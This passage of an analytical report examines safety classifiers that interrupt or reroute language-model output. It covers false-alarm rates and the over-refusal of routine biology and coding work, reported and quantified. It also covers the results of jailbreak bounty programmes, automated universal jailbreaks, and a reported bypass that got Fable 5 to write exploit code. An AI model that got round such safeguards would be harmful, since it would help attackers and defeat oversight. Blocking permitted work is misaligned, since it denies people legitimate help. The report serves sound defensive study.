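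According to OpenAI's developer documentation from the same period, the system also held back the whole response to some suspicious streaming requests while it ran further checks, and started the stream only if the response passed. This avoids having to retract half an answer or ask another model to continue it. But the user has to wait for the complete response, so the delay is easier to justify for a few suspicious requests than for every request. OpenAI could also cut off access for customers whose requests repeatedly triggered alarms.

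ITPro reported in December 2025 that, for cybersecurity, OpenAI was combining refusal training with stronger detection, including systems that block harmful outputs. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave GPT-6 Astra the company's highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical". With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI says the rating requires stronger safeguards, but the rating covers only the model's ability and doesn't show which text the blocking classifiers read or when they act.

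Controls at the research stage are cruder. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It can also stop a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order to do so. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, a model could write another 3,500 tokens in that time. Operators can therefore use the 35-second stop in an emergency, but it would be far too slow to catch a dangerous sentence or a single tool call.

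Google gives developers more control over the threshold. Its 2025 documentation for the Gemini API described adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, as well as some protections that developers could not turn off, such as those for child safety. The adjustable filters used the estimated probability that content was unsafe rather than the severity of the potential harm. A filter could block the prompt or withhold the response, and the developer's program received a reason either way. Google said these filters applied to prompts and responses but did not specify whether a response included the reasoning trace.

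Letting the developer choose works for harms that reasonable services handle differently, and Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label is similar. It would work badly for bioweapons, because the developer might be the person the safeguard is meant to stop.

### When the model is partway through a task

An interruption costs more when the model is working as an agent, because stopping its output doesn't undo the steps it has already taken.

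Suppose an agent running on Fable 5 is repairing the login page of an online shop. After changing two of the four files involved, it opens an old security report stored with the project. The agent is doing nothing wrong, but the report contains working attack code, which triggers a classifier that also checks the files the agent reads.

| Set-up | What happens to the repair |
|---|---|
| Programming interface, no fallback | The program receives a refusal. Two files are new and two are old, and the login page may not work |
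| Fallback to Opus | Opus receives the conversation, including the results of earlier steps, and carries on |
| App with automatic switching off | The conversation pauses with the repair half done until the user decides |

Fallback looks best here, but Opus can't read Fable's reasoning, and the API drops that reasoning when it passes the conversation on. If Fable had reasoned that the last two files must change in a particular order but never wrote this in its visible text, Opus has to work it out again. An agent that keeps its plan in a file or in ordinary messages is easier to resume.

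If a classifier trips partway through a streamed response, the second model, Opus, receives the text written so far but no tool calls from that response. Anthropic also tells developers to remove unfinished calls meant for their own programs from the record before the next turn. A program that runs each call as soon as it appears could therefore send an email that Opus has no record of, and Opus might send it again. Developers can avoid this by waiting until the response is complete before acting on it. But for searches and other tools that Anthropic runs on its own computers, the developer keeps each call that has a matching result.

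The rule that keeps a conversation on the fallback model for about an hour also affects agents more than chatbots. In the example, one old report could cause the rest of the repair to run on Opus, even though the remaining steps have nothing to do with attacks. That may hardly matter when the task is fixing a login page, but it matters more in a long task that the customer gave to Fable because Opus couldn't do it.

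Large tasks often involve subagents, which are further copies of a model that take on parts of the work. A fallback setting on the main agent doesn't cover the model calls that its tools make, so each subagent needs its own. Because the agent and its subagents can produce several refusals in one turn, Anthropic advises developers to allow retries for each request instead of each turn. Ordinary error monitoring won't detect refusals because they count as successful responses, so a developer could find part of a report missing because one subagent stopped. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and completed fallbacks separately and raising an alarm when the gap between the two counts grows.

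If stopping a task halfway would be dangerous, such as when an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database, pausing and calling a person may be safer than automatically handing the work to a weaker model. Better still, the agent can prepare the whole change on a copy and apply it in one step at the end, so that an interruption before that step leaves the original untouched.

### Ending the conversation, and judging it afterwards

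In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its chat apps. The model itself decides when to do this, whereas a separate classifier triggers Fable's fallback. Anthropic intended the ability for extreme cases, after repeated attempts to redirect an abusive user had failed or when the user asked Claude to end the chat. Anthropic told the model not to end a chat when someone might be at risk of harming themselves or others.

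The feature also differs in purpose. Anthropic introduced it mainly out of concern for the model's possible welfare, so judging it as a barrier to dangerous information would be a mistake. The user can immediately open a new chat or edit an earlier message in the old one. A circuit breaker against misuse has to work in the next conversation too, and a model that decides for itself when to stop is vulnerable to the same persuasion that leads it to comply.

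Anthropic's self-assessment, from October 2026, evaluates an exchange after the reply has reached the user, so it doesn't interrupt harmful answers.

Judging later lets a reviewer look at more than one exchange. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. Someone who splits a forbidden project into 50 innocent-looking questions might never trigger a classifier that reads one conversation at a time, but the pattern could be obvious to a reviewer who sees all 50 together.

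## How often is harmless work interrupted, and at what cost?

How often a circuit breaker interrupts harmless work depends largely on its threshold, which developers usually choose by running the classifier on ordinary conversations.

### Setting the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that each classifier refused 0.1% of the real chatbot conversations in WildChat. With a streaming classifier, a developer can do this by recording each conversation's highest score and setting the threshold so that one in a thousand of these scores exceeds it. For 100,000 conversations, the threshold would be just below the hundredth-highest score.

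Anthropic's earlier system had separate classifiers for prompts and answers, so it needed two thresholds. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. The system could refuse at most 5% of single-question WildChat conversations. It could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate in longer WildChat conversations, and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

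Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also flags more harmless ones, because some of each get middling scores. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the developer needs a better classifier. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless chemistry questions at the same level of robustness. Training on examples of permitted content, such as school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, also improved robustness by more than 40%.

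### Why most flags can be wrong

Very few exchanges are harmful, so even an accurate classifier's flags can be mostly wrong. Suppose that 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful, and that a classifier flags 0.05% of all exchanges and catches 95% of the harmful ones. It raises 5,000 flags, of which 95 (1.9%) are right, so it interrupts about 52 harmless exchanges for each harmful one it stops.

The result depends heavily on the assumed number of harmful exchanges. If there were 1,000 instead of 100, and the two rates stayed the same, 19% of the flags would be correct.

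A single flag is therefore weak evidence against a user, and suspending accounts because of one would mostly punish innocent people. Repeated flags are much stronger evidence. When Cunningham and colleagues counted attempts in their paid attack programme, they included only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, because others might have been using the free access for ordinary work.

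The next table extends the example to other thresholds. It assumes that harmful and harmless scores follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the 0.05% row matches the figures above.

| Share of exchanges flagged | Flags | Harmful exchanges caught, out of 100 | Extra false alarms per extra harmful exchange caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 88 | – |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 95 | About 600 |
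| 0.1% | 10,000 | 97 | About 2,800 |
| 1% | 100,000 | Over 99 | About 32,000 |

Each further reduction in missed harm brings more false alarms than the last. The 0.05% threshold averages 52 false alarms per harmful exchange stopped, but moving from 0.01% to 0.05% adds about 600 for each additional harmful exchange stopped. Real scores may not follow bell curves, and attackers change their methods, so only the general pattern is likely to apply in practice.

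### Longer outputs, more false alarms

As with rerouting, the risk of a mistake grows with the length of the output. If each window of text has a chance p of a false trip, and the windows are independent, the chance of at least one false trip in n windows is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the false alarm rate per window, is 1 in 100,000 and each window is 100 tokens, a 2,000-token answer (20 windows) has a 0.02% chance of a false trip. A 200,000-token agent run (2,000 windows) has a chance of about 2%. To lower that to 0.02%, the developer would have to cut p to 1 in 10 million, and the higher threshold needed to do so would miss more harm.

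Real windows aren't independent. If one paragraph of a toxicology report looks suspicious, the next probably does too. If false flags came in clusters of ten, with at most one cluster per run, the average number of flagged windows would stay the same, but only about 0.2% of long runs would contain any. The 2% figure is almost the worst case for a given error rate per window.

Correlation also concentrates false alarms on fewer people. Someone whose agent regularly reads toxicology reports may see it stop in most runs, while someone who uses an agent for bookkeeping never does. Retrying does little to help the toxicologist, because the reports still contain the text that triggered the stop.

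A threshold chosen using short conversations may therefore be much too strict for long reasoning traces and agent runs. Developers should choose it using complete runs of realistic length and examine each field of work separately. A second-stage classifier, as in a cascade, would also help.

### Rates on real traffic

Anthropic has published refusal rates for several systems, but the rates measure different things. The first three rows of the table come from Sharma and colleagues, the next two from Cunningham and colleagues, and the last from Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

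| System | Subject | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | CBRN | Claude.ai traffic refused | About 44% |
| Improved version, 2025 | CBRN | False alarms on Claude.ai traffic | About 1.74% |
| Version for chemistry, 2025 | Chemical weapons only | Increase in refused conversations | 0.38 points |
| Two-classifier design, rebuilt for comparison | CBRN | Queries refused | 0.073% |
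| Probe and classifier, January 2026 | CBRN | Queries it would have refused | 0.05% |
| Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | Cybersecurity, most biology and chemistry, distillation | Sessions in which a safeguard triggered | Under 5% |

The 0.38-point increase comes from a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, so it amounts to about 19 of them. The 0.05% figure comes from far more traffic. Cunningham and colleagues ran that system from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in shadow deployment, where it scored real queries without blocking any.

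Much of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05%, which the paper presents as a large improvement, probably comes from a stricter limit on false alarms. The older two-classifier design, rebuilt with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, refused only 0.073% of production queries. Two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%, slightly less than the final system's 0.05%. The final system's main gains were less computation and better resistance to attack.

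False alarm rates can also be much higher in particular fields than on average. Sharma and colleagues tested the system that raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in general traffic on 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry. The model itself refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, about nine times the increase in general traffic. Expert questions were the hardest for the classifiers to tell from dangerous ones. The false alarm rate was 26% on the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA, compared with 1.5% on the chemistry questions in MMLU.

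These figures don't show that Fable's classifiers are a hundred times less accurate than the January system. A session can contain many queries, and if each had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, 4.9% of 100-query sessions would contain at least one flag. Fable's classifiers also cover far more subjects, and Anthropic deliberately set them to catch requests that were probably harmless. The "less than 5%" figure is an upper limit, and it includes any sessions that the classifiers flagged correctly.

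### Fable 5's false alarms

Within a day of Fable's release, Silicon Canals reported that the classifiers were sending routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines, prions and cancer to the weaker Opus model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic's head of product management had already acknowledged that the system would block some harmless requests at first.

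*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes the effect that outside evaluators measured on their own tests. Fable handed over about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's general index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, it refused about 35%, sometimes switching to Opus partway through. Vals AI, another evaluation company, found that it refused close to 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The long tasks may have triggered the classifiers more often because of their length, but they also covered different subjects, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

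Vals AI also calculated how the refusals affected Fable's scores. With Opus answering the refused questions, Fable scored 93.2% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and came second. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.6% and Fable came 94th. The same change lowered its score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.1% to 74.9%. An engineer could have used Fable for weeks without noticing the refusals that made it nearly useless to a biologist who had no fallback model.

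Anthropic tightened the cybersecurity safeguards before loosening them. At the end of June, after researchers at Amazon had found a way around them, it added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the new classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that some users then complained of restricted coding and blocked questions on basic biology. In the biodefence newsletter *Five Things*, mattsbiodefense (2026) described failing to get Fable to do anything related to biology, including reading data from NMR spectroscopy, a standard way to work out molecular structure.

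These complaints can't show how common the problem was, because people whose work went smoothly had little reason to write about it. But they are consistent with the evaluators' results and with Anthropic's decision to block almost all biology queries at launch.

Anthropic replaced the biology classifier on 6 August. Its staff had consulted internal and external experts and rewritten the constitution, the written rules that separate permitted from restricted content, to describe harmless uses in more detail. They then retrained the classifier on new data made from the revised rules. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology now reach Fable much more often, and doctors can get more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus.

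The 85% is a relative reduction, so it doesn't show how many harmless biology questions the classifier still blocks. Anthropic has also described it in two ways. The August announcement applied it to all biology-related fallbacks, while *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, applied it to harmless questions on elementary biology and medicine. A virology researcher might have noticed no change.

Anthropic also has not published how much harm the old and new classifiers each miss. It says only that the new one still generally triggers on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

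People using Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards, partly because Anthropic changed its policy to let the model look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic still redirects requests to do penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), write exploits or scan compiled programs for flaws.

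False alarms remain common in some fields. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which also covers Fable 5.2, tells people doing routine cybersecurity work to expect high fallback rates. It also advises against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development.

### How cautious should the threshold be?

The case for a low threshold rests on the difference between the two kinds of mistake. Let M be the cost of missing a harmful request, F the cost of interrupting a harmless one, and p the probability that a given request is harmful. Interrupting is worthwhile when

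p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If missing a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as interrupting a harmless one, the developer should interrupt any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. This policy could be right even though nearly everyone interrupted would be innocent. The Fable classifiers are based on the same logic, and block what Anthropic calls a safety margin of requests that it knows are probably harmless.

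Anthropic argues that M is very large in biology. Its tests suggest that Fable could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere, and it cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active weapons programmes. The fallback to Opus also keeps F low. Launching with a narrower classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Anthropic could correct an overly broad classifier after launch, as it did in August.

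The same calculation can justify almost any restriction if M is large enough, so M should count only the harm that the block would prevent. When Anthropic examined the technique that led to the stricter cybersecurity classifier, it found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack. Blocking that behaviour on Fable alone does little to hinder attackers, but it interrupts programmers' work. Anthropic would answer that a wide margin also protects against more serious requests beyond it.

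F also varies between users. A student who gets an Opus answer about mitochondria loses very little. A security team trying to fix a flaw before criminals find it, or a virologist working on a vaccine, may lose the abilities they chose Fable for. These people can also reduce the harms the classifier is meant to prevent, so interrupting them also weakens defence against those harms. An interruption halfway through an agent's task is more damaging still, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some users' sessions stopped in this way.

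Interruptions can also drive customers away. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). If they move to a model with weaker safeguards, a strict threshold on Claude may not reduce the total risk.

Better classifiers can remove false alarms on questions about lab results, because those differ from questions about making a weapon. They help much less when the harmless and harmful requests are the same, because no classifier can tell a vaccine researcher from someone posing as one if both write the same words. Medical research can require such requests, since making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

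Vetted access avoids this by adding information about who is making the request. If a developer has checked a laboratory's identity, purpose and security, a request from it is much less likely to be harmful than the same request from an unknown account. The developer can then use a higher threshold for the laboratory and keep a low one for the public.

Such programmes exist but have been slow to reach their intended users. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, from August, says the company had enrolled the first participants in a programme for life scientists, developed with the US government. Other researchers in biology and chemistry still had to use Opus. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now invites life scientists and security teams to apply through separate verification programmes.

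In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI similarly offers less restricted access to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, acknowledging that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. A large pharmaceutical company can meet that condition fairly easily, but a doctoral student, an independent security researcher or a small laboratory in a poorer country may not be able to, however harmless their work is. An approved account can also be stolen or misused, and its higher threshold for interruption would then let more harmful requests through.

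## Do interruptions hold up against people who adapt to them?

Developers can measure false alarms on ordinary traffic because people with harmless requests aren't trying to beat the classifier. Attackers are trying to beat it, and they change their methods when one fails. A low attack success rate may therefore mean only that the attackers gave up early or used attacks designed for a different defence.

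### Why a fixed set of attacks isn't enough

Testing a defence on a fixed set of attacks gives an average success rate, but an attacker needs only the attack that works best. Suppose a defence always stops 99 out of 100 techniques, and the remaining one succeeds on 90% of requests. The average attack success rate is 0.9%, but someone who tries all 100 techniques and keeps the best one will succeed 90% of the time.

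Anthropic's February 2025 results show how large the difference can be. The company's Constitutional Classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% in a test of 10,000 machine-written prompts, some of them designed to get round classifiers. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a protected model, and within a week one team had used a single jailbreak to get detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

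In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defence, or revises it after seeing how the defence responds. A fair test has to allow both. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes, the reasoning traces of its monitoring models, and versions of the model with some guardrails removed. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could attack the others separately. Few real attackers know this much, but a safeguard that depends on secrecy may fail once someone works out its design.

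Attackers also need enough time and a reason to use it. Even then, the result depends on which attacks the evaluators count. In a November 2026 AISI case study on monitors of AI systems, the choice of attack strategy alone could undermine a claim that a monitor was reliable.

Finally, the test has to measure whether the attacker got anything useful, because disguising a request and its answer can make the model worse at the task. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises to the GPQA Diamond science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with the first and 32.3% with the second. Guessing would score 25%, so the model kept about half of its lead over guessing with the first disguise and about 15% with the second. An attacker using the second disguise has got past the safeguard but can't trust the answers. The difference between the two suggests that a better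 disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

### Representation rerouting

The 2024 tests of representation rerouting included strong attacks, some of which directly manipulated the model's internal representations. But none of the attackers tried to keep the accompanying probes' scores low, so the probes' results apply only to attackers who don't know a probe is there.

Later adaptive tests found rerouting much weaker than first reported.

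Zou and colleagues expected rerouting to work against attacks they hadn't anticipated, but training can disrupt only the hidden states that its own examples produce. An adaptive attacker needs to find only one reliable way to make the model produce harmful text from other states. Protection was weaker for kinds of harm missing from the training text and for harmful text in unfamiliar forms, which suggests that the model can still produce some harmful text this way.

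When a developer releases the weights of a model protected by rerouting, attackers can also test attacks unnoticed on their own computers for as long as they like, and the developer can't repair the copies they have already downloaded. With a monitoring circuit breaker on a hosted model, the developer sees the failed attempts, can suspend the account and can retrain the detector. The same attack success rate is therefore more worrying for a downloadable model than for a hosted one.

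### The 2025 tests of Constitutional Classifiers

In their first large test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. Participants knew the system's architecture. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An automated grader compared each answer with a checklist drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half that model's average score.

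The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained passing answers to all ten questions, although nine had more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report had more than five, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports.

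Participants could usually resubmit once after learning which answers had passed, an advantage that a criminal without scientific training wouldn't have. But they earned the money at half the full detail, which favoured the defence because they had little reason to push further. The grader also probably overrated the usefulness of many of the highest-scoring reports, which relied on very long answers or on harmless-sounding versions of the questions. And the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the test couldn't show that a system fit for everyday use would do as well.

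One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens. Cunningham and colleagues also found that faults in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the whole system as well as the classifier.

Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success would be of limited use to someone making a weapon, because the work has many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation depends heavily on independence, which a universal jailbreak removes because a method that works on one step will probably work on the rest. These tests therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks instead of counting every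 harmful answer.

The public demonstration ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and covered chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants who passed at least one of its eight questions, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight for the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

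The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two respects. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a person making a weapon could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and retrained the classifiers on what it found. But real attackers could keep trying for longer than seven days.

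### Do the newer classifiers do better?

In their January 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems and counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got passing answers to more than five of eight questions. The paper gives no confidence intervals. The intervals in the table treat the number of vulnerabilities as a Poisson variable, which assumes that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate per query.

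| System | Protected model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval | Hours to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 | 27 on average, for four that answered all eight questions |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011–0.0320 | 100, for one that answered all eight |
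| Small text classifier, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 | 33 on average |
| Probe, then a text classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 | 30 |

Anthropic describes the last system as having the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach it has tested. That is true of the observed rates, but a single event says little about the underlying one. For one event, the ends of the interval are the values of λ, the expected number of events, that satisfy

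1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025 and e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025

The solutions are about 0.025 and 5.57. Dividing them by 198 gives a range of 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, which includes the observed rates of all three other systems. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the exchange classifier's rate, they would produce one or none nearly half the time.

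Somewhat better evidence suggests that reading the answer together with the prompt helps. The three systems that do this had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the older design. If all four systems were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 4% of the time. Ranking the three newer systems would take far more testing. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 0.0051 vulnerabilities per thousand queries from one of 0.0088, Anthropic would need roughly 7.5 million queries for each system. The last system's 198,000 queries took an estimated 1,736 hours.

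Even these calculations are optimistic, because attackers learn as they go and several reports may exploit the same idea. A participant who submits thousands of careless automated queries also lowers the rate without making the system safer.

Anthropic also changed the conditions for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, paid extra for more detailed answers and gave participants sample questions with their marking criteria. Most of these changes should have helped the attackers, so the newer systems may be better than the raw comparison suggests, though the new questions could have been easier or harder to get answered than the old ones. The protected model changed too, but Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much, because earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers.

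The discovery times don't establish the ranking either. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the first vulnerability took longest to find in the last system, at 30 hours. But that system had only one vulnerability, and the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery, even when the systems are equally hard to break.

The reward programme also missed some weaknesses. No participant found a jailbreak that got the third system to answer all eight questions, but a footnote reports that expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues don't report whether these experts also attacked the final system. The experts may have included government testers. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),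 found universal jailbreaks in versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic changed the system's architecture in response.

### The bypass of Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government put export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards, prompting the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

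Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow potential jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases by every leading developer. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with the stricter classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

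That figure comes from testing a fixed attack. It shows that Anthropic could reproduce a known technique and train a classifier against it in about two weeks, which is useful evidence of how quickly a developer can repair a monitoring circuit breaker. It doesn't show how often the classifier stops a modified or new technique. Anthropic's announcement also omits how many attempts it counted and how much they varied.

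Blocking 99% of attempts may not be enough against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic says the answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. An account that triggered the classifier hundreds of times would also attract attention.

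The percentage also doesn't measure how much harm the new classifier prevents. Anthropic found that much weaker models could reproduce the exploit, and its draft severity scale for jailbreaks is meant to account for this. The scale scores each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily others could discover it. The total determines a level from 0 to 4, except that a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets level 0 whatever its other scores.

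Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before it became public in December 2021 would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. The same output today would score 0, since every scanner detects the flaw. The finding in the Amazon report, by Anthropic's account, would also score at or near the bottom of the scale, though the government's first response suggests that officials considered it more serious. A company that scores jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in low scores. The draft limits this slightly by letting reviewers raise the calculated level but not lower it.

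An agreed scale would also help with disputed claims. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a separate case during launch week, in which a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable and Anthropic replied that the jailbreak wasn't real. At the end of June, Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model. It now invites security researchers to submit jailbreaks through an ongoing programme, which should provide better evidence over time than a single test before release.

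### What outside testers have found

Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's summary gives no success rate or description of the attacks.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI says it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but its findings also show that experts now have a harder time getting through. AISI reports that one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. The UK government summary of the report describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

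Such figures apply only to the kinds of harm the developer chose to protect against. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, an AISI researcher described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The man who wants to track his girlfriend would probably face the weaker defence, because none of the tests of Constitutional Classifiers covered stalking.

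In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attack took experts months to develop and used hundreds of thousands of queries, sent from accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. Both companies have since added countermeasures.

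AISI concludes that developers shouldn't rely on classifiers that judge one interaction at a time, and should also look for suspicious patterns across many. This could help by limiting how freely an attacker can test new ideas against the classifier, even if the classifier is no more accurate. For example, if a developer suspends any account after 100 trips, and half of an attacker's queries trip the circuit breaker, each account allows about 200 queries. An attack that needs 600,000 queries would then use up about 3,000 accounts. People can still create accounts in bulk, so the developer also has to recognise when many accounts are doing similar things.

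Safeguards vary greatly in strength between companies. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports costs below $300 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with these attacks would cost more than $14,000.

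The test covered each company's safeguards as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the circuit breakers contributed. FAR.AI also warns that its figures assume a low-effort attacker. On some models, an expert who could learn from earlier results found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks, so the cost to a skilled attacker could be much lower.

OpenAI's figures have similar limits. On its collection of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this to better training of the model, so the comparison isn't evidence about the separate classifiers, added with GPT-5.6, that read the model's hidden states. A fixed collection is still useful for checking that old jailbreaks haven't started working again, and OpenAI combines it with new rounds of automated attacks. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours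 to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, but that figure doesn't show how many it found or how good the search was.

### Interruptions inside a reasoning trace

Long reasoning gives a circuit breaker more text to check, but attackers can influence that text too. Researchers have used long reasoning traces to weaken models' refusals. A circuit breaker that acts during the reasoning could stop such an attack before the answer begins, provided attackers can't easily fool it as well.

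The large tests with paid attackers don't settle whether interruptions hold up against people who adapt to them. Sharma and colleagues tested a chatbot with preset questions, and neither they nor Cunningham and colleagues report separate results for interruptions inside a reasoning trace. Ri and colleagues tested reminders and deletions inside the trace, but with fixed prompts, so nobody rewrote a prompt after seeing that a reminder had stopped it. Attack success rates were already between 21% and 87%, and would probably rise if attackers could rewrite their prompts this way.

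PSR and SafeRemind look especially vulnerable because they rely on the protected model's own judgement. An argument that leads the model to treat a harmful request as innocent may also defeat the check. A separate classifier can reach a different result from the model, so an attacker has to get past both.

Anthropic's probe reads a model's hidden states, which the company argues are much harder for attackers to manipulate than the model's output. But much of the published evidence for the probe comes from about 7,000 stored attacks that people had written against other defences. The later test with 198,000 queries let attackers adapt, but they faced the probe and the text classifier together, so it gives no separate result for the probe.

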